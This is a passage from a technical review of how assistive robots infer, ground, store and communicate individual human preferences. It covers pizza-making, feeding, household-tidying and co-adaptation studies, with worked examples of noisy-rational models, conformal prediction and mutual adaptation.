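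The robot also reads too much into mistakes. Suppose she has no preference between two actions, but one makes one point less progress. With a β of 1, she picks the worse action 27% of the time. With a β of 10, she would do so about once in 22,000 choices. A robot that assumes a β of 10 therefore takes an ordinary mistake as evidence of a preference, because its model includes no other reason for choosing the worse action.

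A wrong β for the buttons did less harm in this experiment. The simulated presses were perfectly reliable, and the final error was 0.12 when the robot assumed a β of 1 for them and 0.10 when it assumed 10. A much lower β did more harm in the first experiment, where one condition used 0.1 throughout, so the robot treated perfect button presses as almost random. With explicit feedback alone, the error in that condition was 0.44, the highest of any combination.

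### Twenty-one people making pizza

Candon and colleagues then invited 21 people, 16 of them students, to make pizzas with a real robot arm. A second robot on the table talked to them and occasionally reminded them to use the two feedback buttons. Each person made a practice pizza, picked a preference from a list, talked through some examples to check that they understood it, and made three more pizzas.

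The learning took place afterwards, on the recorded data. The researchers estimated each person's β from the practice pizza, then compared what the robot would have learned from each kind of feedback. A "conflicting action" is one the robot would take with its learned weights but the person's true weights rule out.

| Feedback | Final error (standard error) | Conflicting actions (standard error) |
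|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 0.911 (0.062) | 33.3% (6.7) |
| Explicit | 1.005 (0.070) | 46.6% (6.7) |
| Combined | 0.849 (0.055) | 36.4% (5.8) |

The overall test for a difference in error gave *p* = 0.07. If the kind of feedback made no difference, gaps at least this large would occur in about 7% of such studies, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Explicit feedback had a significantly higher error than the average of all three conditions (*p* = 0.037). Candon and colleagues did not test for differences between pairs of conditions, and they advise caution.

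The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.067 for the difference between any two conditions. Combined feedback beat explicit feedback by 0.156, more than twice that, so this difference may well be real. It beat implicit feedback by only 0.062, which could easily be due to chance. Implicit feedback alone led to the fewest conflicting actions, but its lead over combined feedback was only 3 percentage points, and each figure has a standard error of about 6 points.

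The study therefore gives some reason to think that a cook's actions teach a robot more than her button presses do. It can't show whether adding the presses makes the robot do better or worse. The disagreement between the two measures could also be real, because the error counts every weight, while conflicts depend only on the weights that change what the robot does. Even in the best condition, about one in three robot actions conflicted with what the person wanted.

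The study's design may also have made implicit feedback look more effective than it would be in practice. Participants had just chosen a preference from a list and rehearsed it, so they probably followed it more deliberately than a cook at home, who may never have thought about her habits.

### When the robot does not know the goal either

PIE's robot knows which ingredients belong on the pizza, but a robot at home may not. Suppose the sauce is on and the cook leaves the cheese where it is. She may be making a marinara, which has no cheese (an intention), or she may like to add the cheese last (a preference). A robot that assumes every pizza gets cheese will conclude that she likes to add it last, even if she is making a marinara.

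It can avoid this by keeping a probability for each pair of intention and preference. It can then use her later actions to tell the pairs apart, since she will either add the cheese at the end or put the pizza in the oven without it. In 2024, Van der Spaa and colleagues studied this joint problem for people and robots that move objects together. Their robot starts with a general model of how people behave and revises its estimates of both intentions and preferences as it works with a person.

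In an example from Newman, a robot helping to organise a cupboard puts an object on the wrong shelf, and the person moves it. The robot infers that she keeps blue things on the bottom shelf and places the next one correctly. As with the glasses in the dishwasher, though, she might have moved the first object for another reason, such as because it was fragile. In Newman's method, a network trained on many people's preferences makes a first estimate, and a simpler linear model then adapts it to the user. In Newman's tests, a linear model without that first estimate still performed worse than the full method after 20 episodes.

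### COOPERA: learning over several days

Making three pizzas takes less than an hour, but a household robot has weeks to learn someone's preferences. In *COOPERA*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) study this longer period with simulated people in simulated homes. A language model plays each person, who has their own personality and habits. For every hour from 9 in the morning to 9 at night, the model chooses an intention, such as setting the dinner table, and divides it into three or five tasks.

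The robot watches a video of a simulated person's first task and has to work out how to help with the rest. A model that handles images and text proposes several intentions that could explain what she is doing, and another network filters them using the time of day, what she did earlier, and a profile of her traits and habits. The robot then chooses its own tasks in the same way. In the evening, the person gives feedback on its help, and the robot updates the profile and retrains the filters, so it learns from explicit as well as implicit feedback.

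The success score is high only if the robot proposes most of the tasks the person wanted and few others. On the last day, the scores were:

| Setting | Full method | Without personal traits | Without earlier activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one home, 5 days | 0.505 | 0.481 | 0.452 |
| One person, a new home each day, 5 days | 0.465 | 0.443 | 0.414 |
| Three people in turn, one home, 9 days | 0.439 | 0.239 | 0.408 |
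| Three people in turn, three homes, 9 days | 0.344 | 0.206 | 0.299 |

Knowing a person's traits made little difference when the robot served only that person, but a large difference when three people took turns. Ma and colleagues attribute the large difference to the robot's difficulty in telling the three apart without knowing their traits.

What the robot had learned also transferred better to a new home than to a new person. In an unfamiliar home with the same person, earlier experience raised the score from 0.269 to 0.465. With an unfamiliar person, earlier experience with three others raised it only from 0.258 to 0.343. This fits the idea that a robot has to learn each person's preferences separately, although a language model created the differences between these people.

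The robot's model came from the same family as the one that simulated the people, which may have made them easier to predict. When Ma and colleagues gave the robot a different model, its score with three people in one home fell from 0.439 to 0.362. The replacement was also smaller, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

The researchers also tested the robot with six real people. When it followed intentions they had recorded over five days, it scored 0.498 in the easiest setting, almost the same as with simulated people. When the participants took the simulated person's place and typed in what they wanted to do, it scored 0.488. Real schedules were therefore about as predictable as invented ones. The robot did not physically help any of the participants.

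Even a perfect score would show only that the robot can predict what someone will do next. For example, a robot may learn that a woman usually reads at nine, but she may still prefer to fetch the book herself.

### Learning how to feed someone without asking

*Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (Qin, Ban and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on how the robot helps. In its simulations, a robot arm feeds a person, gives her a drink or washes her arm in bed. At first the robot's reward covers only finishing the task. The person's reward also includes penalties for spills, for contact in the wrong place and for too much force, typically above 10 newtons. The robot doesn't know how heavily she weighs each penalty. For example, one simulated user hates spills but hardly minds force, while another cares most about force.

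The method adds two parts to a standard learning algorithm. One predicts how the person's joints are about to move, so that the arm can move with her. The other estimates the weights of her preferences from recorded interactions, without asking her anything, and adds those preferences to the robot's reward. They count for more as the robot succeeds more often, so it learns to deliver the food first and to do so gently later.

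In the feeding task, the person's total reward, averaged over four sets of preferences, was 118.7 with the full method and 109.1 with the standard algorithm. Movement prediction alone gave 118.2, so estimating the person's preferences added only 0.5 to the total, but it reduced the spill penalty from 2.9 to 0.7 and the penalty for excessive force from 4.6 to 0.3. In the bed-bathing task, the full method succeeded in 60% of attempts and the standard algorithm in 15%.

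The robot and the simulated person learned together, and training for the feeding task took about 12 hours of computing. It required more spoonfuls than a real person would tolerate while the robot learned her preferences. The simulated users all disliked spills and rough contact, differing only in how much, so a gentle, careful default might have suited every one of them. Qin and colleagues did not include a preference where people want opposite things, such as whether the spoon should come from the front or the side.

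## Turning a learned preference into a decision

*Grounding* means connecting a stated or inferred preference to the objects, measurements and actions available to the robot. For example, a robot may have good evidence that a woman dislikes having the fork near her face, but before it can act on this, it has to locate her face with its camera and translate "near" into a number of centimetres.

Designers can't settle these connections once for everybody. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023) describes an assistive robot that moves a cup to within inches of the user's face because it has no representation of personal space. Bobu adds that what counts as "close" varies with the person and the context.

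### From "not so close to my face" to a new movement

Suppose the diner who cannot use her arms says "not so close to my face" while the fork hovers 10 centimetres from her lips between bites. The robot has to get from her words to a different movement, and it can go wrong at every step:

| Step | A good result | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the words | "Not so close to my face" | The robot misses the "not" and brings the fork closer |
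| Work out what she means | The fork should keep away while it waits between bites | The robot applies the rule to the bite as well and stops feeding her |
| Choose a feature | Distance from the tip of the fork to her lips | The robot measures from its gripper, which is further back |
| Set a threshold | At least 25 centimetres | She meant 40, so the fork still bothers her |
| Plan the movement | The fork waits 25 centimetres away and approaches when she opens her mouth | The new waiting position blocks her view of the person she is talking to |

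She asked for a distance greater than 10 centimetres but didn't specify how much greater or when the rule applies. If each step goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five go right only 77% of the time. She sees only the final movement, so she can't tell which step failed unless the robot says how it understood her, for instance "I'll wait further back between bites."

The threshold can matter more than the strength of her preference. Suppose the fork approaches at 10 centimetres a second, each second costs 1 point, and each centimetre inside the threshold costs *w* points. If the fork waits at a distance of *d* centimetres, the score for one bite is

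$$\text{score} = -\frac{d}{10} - w\,\max(0,\ 25-d)$$

When *w* is below 0.1, the robot waits as close as it can. At any *w* above 0.1, it waits at exactly 25 centimetres, so learning that she feels ten times more strongly about the distance would not change where it waits. If she wanted 40 centimetres, no value of *w* would make the robot wait that far away.

### When the robot has no feature for what she cares about

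If the robot doesn't measure the distance to her face, it has to attribute her reaction to the features it does measure, as in the earlier example where a push to lower a mug also taught the robot to carry coffee nearer the laptop.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) detect this problem by having the robot estimate β, the measure of consistency in the noisy-rational model, together with the weights instead of fixing it in advance. If her behaviour looks almost random under every possible list of weights, the estimate of β is low, which suggests that she cares about something the robot doesn't measure.

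Suppose a robot carrying a cup has features only for height above the table and distance from a laptop, and a person can push the cup in four directions. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes down 90% of the time, and someone who wants it away from the laptop pushes right 90% of the time, with the remaining pushes spread evenly over the other directions. If the person is pushing for a reason the robot has no feature for, each direction has a probability of 25%. The person pushes left, away from her face. That push had a probability of 3.3% under each of the two preferences the robot can represent, so a missing feature is 7.5 times as likely as either of them. After a second push to the left, it is 56 times as likely.

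But if her face and the laptop are both on the left, she pushes right. Avoiding the laptop is then 3.6 times as likely an explanation for her push as a missing feature, so the robot wrongly learns to avoid the laptop.

The same thing happened when 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to the table. When they kept the cup away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, it had high confidence in the correct weights for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. Its confidence was low for all weights when they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which it had no feature for. From another starting position, however, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from those, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

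The robot can learn less from a correction when it has low confidence that its features explain the person's push. Bobu and colleagues multiply the usual change in the weights by the probability that they do. If that probability is 10%, the unintended change to the laptop weight in the mug example would be a tenth as large.

In a test of this adjustment, another 12 people corrected how a robot carried a cup. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the adjustment brought its final behaviour significantly closer to the target, and participants reported less unintended learning. When the robot had the feature, the adjustment made no significant difference. The method therefore prevents some mistaken learning with little drawback, but a robot that lacks the feature still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

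Low confidence also has other causes. The robot's feature for height added up the distance to the table along the whole path, so the best path dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually because that felt natural, so the robot interpreted their demonstrations as poor attempts. Adding more features doesn't solve the detection problem either, because some wrong combination of them is then more likely to fit.

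### Teaching a new feature by moving the arm

Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, it can ask the person to teach it that feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, propose a kind of lesson called a *feature trace*. To teach the feature "distance from her face", for example, the person moves the arm close to her face and then guides it away until she is comfortable. The journal version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), specifies that the robot asks for a feature trace whenever its estimate of β falls below a set threshold.

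The robot assumes that the feature's value falls from near 1 at the start of a trace to near 0 at the end. This makes a single trace very informative. A trace with 39 recorded positions, the average in one experiment, contains 741 pairs in which the earlier position should have the higher value. A small neural network learns from these pairs to give any position of the arm a value between 0 and 1. The robot then returns to the push it couldn't explain and uses that push to set a weight on the new feature.

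A trace also helps set the threshold, because the person shows where "close" ends instead of naming a number. One feature in the experiments was personal space, which extended further in front of a person than to the side.

Twelve people taught a simulated robot arm three features, including personal space, by dragging it with a cursor. Their features were much more accurate than untrained ones, and not significantly worse than those taught by the experts who had designed the method. Rewards built on the participants' features were also more accurate than rewards that a neural network learned from full demonstrations, even though experts had given those demonstrations on a real robot. But all the participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. At home, a person would first have to work out what was bothering her, and she might only be able to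 say that the robot's movement felt uncomfortable. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

### Asking about a feature the person neglected

Sometimes the robot's model includes the right feature, but the person's demonstrations give little evidence of how much she cares about it. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may carry it 10 centimetres from a laptop one time and 40 the next. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have had too much else to think about.

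In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations, comparing the variation with simulations in which a demonstrator either attended to the feature or ignored it. The robot then names the feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives extra weight to what they show about that feature.

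In simulation, the robot usually learned faster with these questions than with questions about random features. Twelve people then taught a real arm to carry a mug. The table shows how three extra demonstrations changed the robot's performance, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best test movements:

| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Average change |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
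| Showed its current movement | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

The gain is small, and most of it seems to come from the extra weight. Without it, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the robot slightly worse. When all three conditions received the extra weight, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature still matters, because otherwise there is no good reason to assume that the person was attending to it. Participants did not find the explanations less tiring. Five liked them best, five preferred to see the robot's movement, and two preferred no guidance.

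The study told people to care about all four features and always named the right one, so it didn't test whether the robot can distinguish neglect from indifference. In the simulations with irrelevant objects, a language model first removed any feature that a typical person would not consider necessary. This avoids pointless questions about the distance to an apple, but it could also remove features that matter only to people with unusual preferences, which are the preferences a robot most needs to ask about.

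### Language models as translators

The diner who cannot use her arms cannot guide the robot's arm, but she can still say what she wants. Large language models can provide much of the mapping between her words and the robot's measurements.

Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Interaction*, use a language model to turn one instruction into three things:

- a sequence of skills, such as picking up a screwdriver and handing it over
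- short computer programs that score how well a movement fits the request
- settings for the controller that keeps the person safe

For "not so close to my face", a program of this kind could look up the positions of the fork and the face, compute the distance between them, and return a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the distance. The model gets ready-made functions for these operations, so it mostly has to combine them. For safety, the model chooses among controllers and settings that engineers have prepared. One controller guarantees that the robot stops before any contact, while others allow slow or soft contact. A mistranslated request can still produce a movement the person dislikes, but not one at an unsafe speed.

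The robot then estimates, for each step of a plan, the probability *Q* that it can carry out the step and the probability *F* that the step satisfies the person. It looks for the plan with the highest product of these estimates. Suppose one plan has *Q* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.2, and another has *Q* = 0.6 and *F* = 0.5. If the robot added the estimates, it would choose the first plan, which she probably won't like, by 1.15 to 1.10, but because it multiplies them, it chooses the second by 0.30 to 0.19. The designer also doesn't have to decide how much preferences count relative to the goal. However, a plan with *F* = 0 scores no better than an impossible one, even though a person who can't have her first choice would often accept her second.

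Eighteen people, 16 of them with robotics experience, tested the system by having a robot arm hand them a screwdriver. Of these, 94% preferred a robot instructed to point the handle towards them over one that considered only whether the handover would succeed. This is weak evidence for personalisation, because nearly everyone wants the handle and a good default would have pointed it that way. Participants then gave their own instructions, and 83% agreed that the system took their preferences into account. But only 67% (12 people) preferred the result to that of the standard instruction about the handle. Everyone tried their own instruction last, so the order may have affected this comparison.

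In simulated tasks where the robot rearranged objects, the model wrote working programs in all 45 trials. It performed worst on vague requests, such as placing something "as far left of the table as possible". When a request was very different from the examples in its prompt, it tended to output a made-up preference instead of an empty program. Translation took 29 seconds on average with the GPT-4 model of early 2024, which is a long wait for someone being fed.

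### Preferences that are easier to see than to describe

Some preferences are hard to express as a distance or an angle. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that picks up a bag of chips by squeezing the middle, when the owner wants the chips whole. The robot could learn this preference by having the owner rank videos of its attempts, but collecting 200 rankings for one task took the researchers about a day.

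*What Matters to You?* (2023) introduced RAPL, a method that uses a person's rankings to teach the robot what to look at. It starts with a vision network that already turns images into lists of numbers. The person ranks sets of three videos, and training adjusts the network until videos she ranks close together get similar numbers. Videos of two grasps at the edge of the bag should get similar numbers even if the lighting differs, and a video of a grasp in the middle should get very different ones.

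The robot can then score a new attempt by how closely it matches behaviour she likes. It uses *optimal transport*, which matches the frames of one video to those of another so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. The smaller that difference, the higher the reward. On a real arm, Tian and colleagues built this reward from 20 human rankings, used it to generate many more rankings automatically, and trained the robot's policy on those. The tasks were grasping the bag, picking up a cup and putting a fork in a bowl. They report that RAPL needed a fifth of the human preference data otherwise required.

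This makes visual preferences much easier to teach, but the artificial rankings repeat any mistake the network made with the original 20. If every good grasp in the videos happened near the left side of the table, the robot might learn to prefer the left side. Its owner would have trouble discovering this, because the network's numbers have no names like "distance from the face" that the robot could use in a question.

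### Remembering preferences

A robot that has learned a preference at lunch should still follow it at dinner. It can store the preference as a number, a trained network, or a sentence. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) chose sentences for *TidyBot*, a robot that puts away objects from the floor. Suppose a user tells it that white socks and a yellow shirt go in the drawer, while black and purple shirts go in the closet. A language model condenses these examples into a rule, such as "light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet", and applies it to clothes the user never mentioned. Using such rules, the model chose the correct place for 91.2% of unseen objects in a text benchmark, and the real robot put away 85% of objects in its tests.

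The owner can read such a rule and correct it, which he can't do with the weights of a network. But a few examples usually fit several rules. The drawer may be where he keeps the shirts he wears at home, which happen to be light.

Since then, many robots have begun to use *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movement. These networks have no separate list of features with weights to adjust, so personalising them means changing the input or training the network further. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) changes the input so that the robot can pick out one person's cup. *Drive My Way* (2026) aligns such a model with how each person wants a car to drive. Finding the right cup is a matter of identifying which object the request refers to, while driving style is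 closer to the diner's request about the fork.

It is also unclear how well the underlying models follow individual wishes. *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (2026) points out that existing tests mostly cover skills such as recognising objects. It introduces a preliminary benchmark in which each preference belongs to one user, is given with the task, and may differ from what most people want. Some preferences concern allergies, so ignoring them could be dangerous.

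A benchmark like this tests whether a model follows a preference it has just received. A household robot that keeps a profile of its user, as COOPERA's did, also has to find the preference among everything it has stored, perhaps months later. If the robot stored only "keep away from her face", it might refuse to wipe the user's mouth. A more useful entry would record the task, the distance, the date, and whether the user stated the preference or the robot inferred it. The robot could then give more weight to what the user said than to what it inferred, and occasionally check old entries with the user.

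Some information is too important to depend on a search of the robot's stored entries. If the robot finds the right entry 98% of the time and prepares three meals a day, it will overlook a nut allergy about once every 17 days. An allergy belongs with the safety constraints, which the robot checks at every meal.

### When the robot is too unsure to act

Even with a good memory, the robot will often find several plausible interpretations of a request. An earlier calculation showed when asking a question is worthwhile, but it assumed that a robot with 60% confidence is right 60% of the time. The probabilities that language models give often differ from their actual accuracy.

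*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that checks a model's probabilities against past cases, to decide when a robot should ask for help. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model lists a few possible next actions and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. It acts if one option remains and asks for help if several do.

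The threshold comes from examples with known answers. Suppose the designers have nine requests and know what each person meant. The model gave the correct options these probabilities:

0.92, 0.85, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.55, 0.41, 0.30, 0.12

They want the correct option to survive at least 80% of the time. With *n* examples and an acceptable error rate ε (epsilon), the rule is to count down from the highest probability to position

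$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 0.30, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30.

Now the diner says "not so close", and the model proposes four readings:

| Reading | Probability | Kept at 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait further away between bites | 0.48 | Yes |
| Approach from the side | 0.33 | Yes |
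| Move more slowly | 0.12 | No |
| Stop feeding her | 0.07 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks whether she wants the fork further back or from the side. If "wait further away" had received 0.81, the robot would have acted without asking. For a 90% guarantee, *k* is 9 and the threshold falls to 0.12, so the question would have three options. For 95%, *k* is 10, which is more than the number of examples, so the robot would have to keep every option until the designers had at least 19 examples.

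KnowNo's guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. A bad model leaves more options on the list, so the robot asks more often. But the guarantee requires new requests to come from the same mix of people and situations as the examples, and it covers only whether the correct option is on the list. No threshold can keep an option the model never proposes, so KnowNo adds an option for "none of these". The guarantee extends to the robot's choice of action only if the person answers its question correctly, and it doesn't cover whether the arm carries out the action safely (a later section discusses safe movement under uncertainty).

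The guarantee is also an average across users, so an 80% guarantee can hold even if the list always includes the right option for four users and never does for the fifth. The fifth user is likely to have unusual preferences, and the robot would keep misunderstanding her while meeting its target. Calibrating on her requests alone would protect her, but for a 95% guarantee she would have to explain what she meant at least 19 times, and start again if her preferences changed.

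## What it means to close the loop between person and robot

A diner leans away from the fork, so the robot holds the next bite further back. She notices, and a few bites later she is sitting still again. Each of them has changed in response to the other, which is what makes this a closed loop. Two update rules make the definition exact:

$$\hat w_{t+1} = f(\hat w_t,\ a^H_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = g(m_t,\ a^R_t)$$

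Here $\hat w_t$ is the robot's estimate of her preferences at step *t*, and *m<sub>t</sub>* is what she expects the robot to do and what she thinks it has learned. Her action *a<sup>H</sup>* depends on *m<sub>t</sub>*, and the robot's action *a<sup>R</sup>* depends on $\hat w_t$.

The loop is closed only if both rules apply. Without the first, the robot behaves the same whatever she does, and she has to do all the adjusting. Without the second, she would act the same with any robot.

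### Three time scales

| Time scale | What the robot changes | What the person changes |
|---|---|---|
| Within a movement (up to a few seconds) | The path, speed or force of the movement | Her posture, grip or timing |
| Within a task (minutes) | Its estimate of her preferences and its next action | How she corrects it and which jobs she leaves to it |
| Across sessions (days or weeks) | What it has stored and how it starts next time | Her habits and how far she trusts it |

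A robot can close the loop at one time scale but not at another. For example, a feeding arm might stop within half a second whenever the diner coughs, but hold the fork at the wrong distance for a year because it doesn't use the diner's reactions to adjust that distance.

Lasting changes also need more evidence than immediate ones. A cough has to stop the fork at once, but if she flinches because the soup is hot, that shouldn't change the fork's position for the rest of the week.

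Even fast adjustments can be mutual. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of research on two-way adaptation, includes work on an interface that people control with muscle signals. The user and the decoder, which interprets the signals, adapt to each other.

A robot that learns a person's preferences once and then acts on them never revises its estimate, so it closes the loop at most within a single movement. The evidence it learned from also depends on how it behaved at the time, because the person was responding to that behavior. For example, if the untrained robot stopped the fork too far away, the diner had to stretch her neck to reach it. The robot may then conclude that she likes to lean forward, and keep stopping the fork too far away at every meal.

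Several of the studies described so far never closed the loop. In Candon and colleagues' pizza study, for example, nobody worked with a robot that had learned from them. But the people who pushed Bajcsy and colleagues' robot arm felt its behavior change while they were still teaching it.

### How a robot shows what it has learned

Most of this report has been about information that passes from the person to the robot. Closing the loop means that information about the robot's learning also passes back to the person. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish two forms of this communication. It is implicit when the person works out what the robot has learned by watching it, and explicit when the robot uses a signal, such as a sentence, a picture or a vibration, to convey what it has learned.

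A robot's questions can implicitly show a person what the robot has learned and what it hasn't. Suppose a robot has learned to pick up a chair leg but not where to put it. It can show the person two movements that both reach for the leg but then carry it to different places. *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, Losey's 2025 review of his group's work, describes a robot that exaggerates the difference in height between two movements so that the person can see it is unsure about height.

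The robot's movements have to show the person what it has learned while also getting its job done. Losey's group has the robot make its movements as revealing as possible without letting performance fall below a limit. Habibian and colleagues also point out that the less teaching a robot needs, the fewer chances a person has to see what it has learned.

To send explicit signals, the robot first has to estimate where it is uncertain. One method trains several policies on the same demonstrations and compares their outputs. The robot counts as confident if five policies would put a cup down within a centimetre of each other, and as unsure if their placements are spread over 30 centimetres. Losey's group wrapped a robot arm in inflatable bags that swell when the policies' outputs differ, so a person guiding the arm can feel the change under their hands without looking away from the task.

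The policies can also agree on something false. If the person happened to put the cup on the left in every demonstration, all five may have learned "left" when she meant "near the sink". The bags would stay flat, and she would have no reason to teach that part again.

A vibration or a swelling bag has no obvious meaning, and what the robot needs to convey changes as it learns. Losey's group therefore lets the robot adjust its signals to maximise

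$$I(a^H; \theta \mid s) = H(a^H \mid s) - H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

where *s* is the situation and θ now stands for what the robot has learned. This has the same form as the information gain that robots use to choose questions, but here it is large when the person teaches differently depending on what the robot knows.

A coffee-making robot might be equally likely to be unsure about the cup or about the machine. If the person demonstrates each half the time regardless of the robot's signal, the measure is 0 bits. If the signal leads her to demonstrate the part the robot is unsure about nine times out of ten, the measure is 0.53 bits. It would also be 0.53 bits if, nine times out of ten, she demonstrated the part the robot already knew. Any reliable connection between signal and demonstration raises the measure, so designers still have to check that the signals improve the teaching.

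Signals take effort to interpret, and Losey reports a game-theoretic analysis in which communication isn't worthwhile when it could barely improve performance or when the person struggles to understand the signal. The right channel also depends on the person. The diner who cannot use her arms won't feel an inflatable bag on the robot, but the robot could say "I'll wait further back between bites" and then do it.

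#### Teaching a robot to assemble a chair

Habibian and colleagues tested the return path with 12 people aged 21 to 35, who taught a robot arm to put the legs on a small chair. The robot began with a partial understanding of the task. Participants could stop it at any time and move the arm to the right place, and it retrained on each correction. Everyone taught it in three ways:

- by watching its movements only
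- with a screen that marked the points the robot had learned to reach, in green if it was confident and in red if it wasn't
- with a headset that drew the same points in the room, and a wristband that squeezed when the robot neared a point it was unsure about

When people had only the robot's movements to judge from, they misread what it was attempting in 35% of trials. For example, they might see it heading for the left leg and "correct" it towards the right one. With the screen or the headset, their corrections matched what the robot was attempting in every trial. The robot's errors were lower with the screen than with movement alone, and lowest with the headset and wristband.

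Participants nevertheless gave the screen the highest preference scores, because the headset was heavy and uncomfortable. They also trusted the robot significantly more with the screen than with movement alone. The difference in trust between the headset and movement alone was not significant.

The study doesn't make clear which part of the signal helped, because the displays showed both where the arm was heading and how confident it was. Knowing where the arm is heading may be enough to avoid correcting the wrong leg. People's answers about whether they had adapted to the robot didn't differ between conditions, and the two items on that scale didn't agree well enough for Habibian and colleagues to count it as reliable. So the study shows that displays improved the teaching in this task, but it provides little evidence about how people adapt.

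Gombolay, in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, cites work by Gopalan and colleagues in which people became worse at teaching a robot when they could troubleshoot only by watching its attempts. His group's robot instead gives people feedback on their teaching. It estimates how a particular person's corrections go wrong, such as by coming too late or being too strong, and tells the person how to improve. This feedback improved what the robot learned.

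This kind of feedback has risks. Gombolay reports that people judge their own ability as teachers partly by what they believe the robot thinks of them, and that some groups blame themselves when the robot fails. A diner who hears that her corrections come too late may stop correcting the robot.

### When both partners adapt at once

*Co-adaptation* is the process in which person and robot each change in response to the other. It sounds like an improvement on a robot that does all the adapting, but two willing partners can get in each other's way. Here a robot hands bowls to a cook across a wide counter:

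| Step | The robot offers the bowl | She reaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the left | On the right | They miss |
| 2 | On the right, to suit her | On the left, to suit the robot | They miss again |

Both saw the mismatch and made a sensible change. If only one of them had switched, the handover would have worked. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor have the same trouble when they both step to the same side.

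Let α (alpha) be the probability that she switches after a mismatch and ρ (rho) the probability that the robot does. The next handover works if exactly one of them switches, which has the probability

$$\alpha(1-\rho) + \rho(1-\alpha)$$

If the person and the robot both always switch, the handover never works. If both toss a coin, it works half the time. A robot that knows α, the probability that she switches, can do better. Suppose she switches 80% of the time. The handover then works with a probability of 80% if the robot stays where it is and only 20% if it switches. When α is below one half, the robot should switch. So if the robot has estimated α correctly, its best choice at this counter is sometimes not to adapt. The robot could also tell her where to expect the handover, for example by saying "on your left".

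The same thing can happen within a movement. Suppose the fork stops 10 centimetres short of the diner's mouth. If the robot moves it forward 10 centimetres while she also leans forward 10, they overshoot by 10 centimetres. If each moves 5 centimetres, the fork reaches her mouth.

#### Robots that estimate how willing a person is to adapt

In the 2010s, Nikolaidis and several collaborators built robots around a quantity α, which they called the person's adaptability. In one of their tasks, also used in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a person and a robot carry a table that they can turn clockwise or anticlockwise. If they disagree, the person switches to the robot's direction with probability α. The model assumes that she reacts only to the last few moves, because she has little time to think.

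In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to *shared autonomy*, in which the person's commands and the robot's own decisions together determine the movement. The robot doesn't know α at the start, so it considers five values, from 0 (she never gives way) to 1 (she always does), and updates their probabilities as she moves a joystick. If all five start out equally likely, the robot's average estimate of α is 0.5. One clear refusal to follow the robot lowers that to 0.25, and a second lowers it to 0.17.

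In the experiment, 51 participants used the joystick to guide a robot arm in clearing two bottles off a table. Each participant said beforehand which bottle the robot should take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice. The robot's reward was 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the preferred one, minus 0.32 for each step in which it openly disagreed with the person. Ignoring discounting, the penalty for more than three such steps would exceed the one-point advantage of the better bottle. The robot therefore insisted on the better bottle for a while, then switched to the preferred one if the person held firm.

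Each participant worked with one of three robots, three times in a row:

- The fixed robot always went for the better bottle and ignored the joystick.
- The one-way robot always followed the person's choice.
- The mutually adapting robot estimated α and decided whether to insist.

With the mutually adapting robot, 9 of 16 people guided the arm to the better bottle in the last trial, and 12 did so at least once. With the one-way robot, only 2 of 17 changed their choice, so the mutually adapting robot's insistence must have caused most of the switching. People trusted the mutually adapting robot significantly more than the fixed one, but not significantly more or less than the one-way robot. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarises similar results from joint carrying and from people and robots moving around each other.

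With so few people per group, the absence of a significant difference in trust doesn't show that trust was equal. The task also made it easy to give way. Participants had no reason to care which bottle went first, and the researchers had told those with an adapting robot that it "has a mind of its own". In this report's terms, the robot talked people out of a preference about order because a designer had scored the other order one point higher. That is reasonable if the preferred bottle is too heavy for the arm. It would be much less reasonable if a diner wanted her potato before her peas. (A later section deals with robots that change what people want.)

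A person also adapts as she learns what the robot can't do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a table-clearing task in which the person at first doesn't know that the robot can't locate one of the bins and may knock another off the table. After seeing this happen, she can move the bins out of the way. The model can also represent people who adapt only partly.

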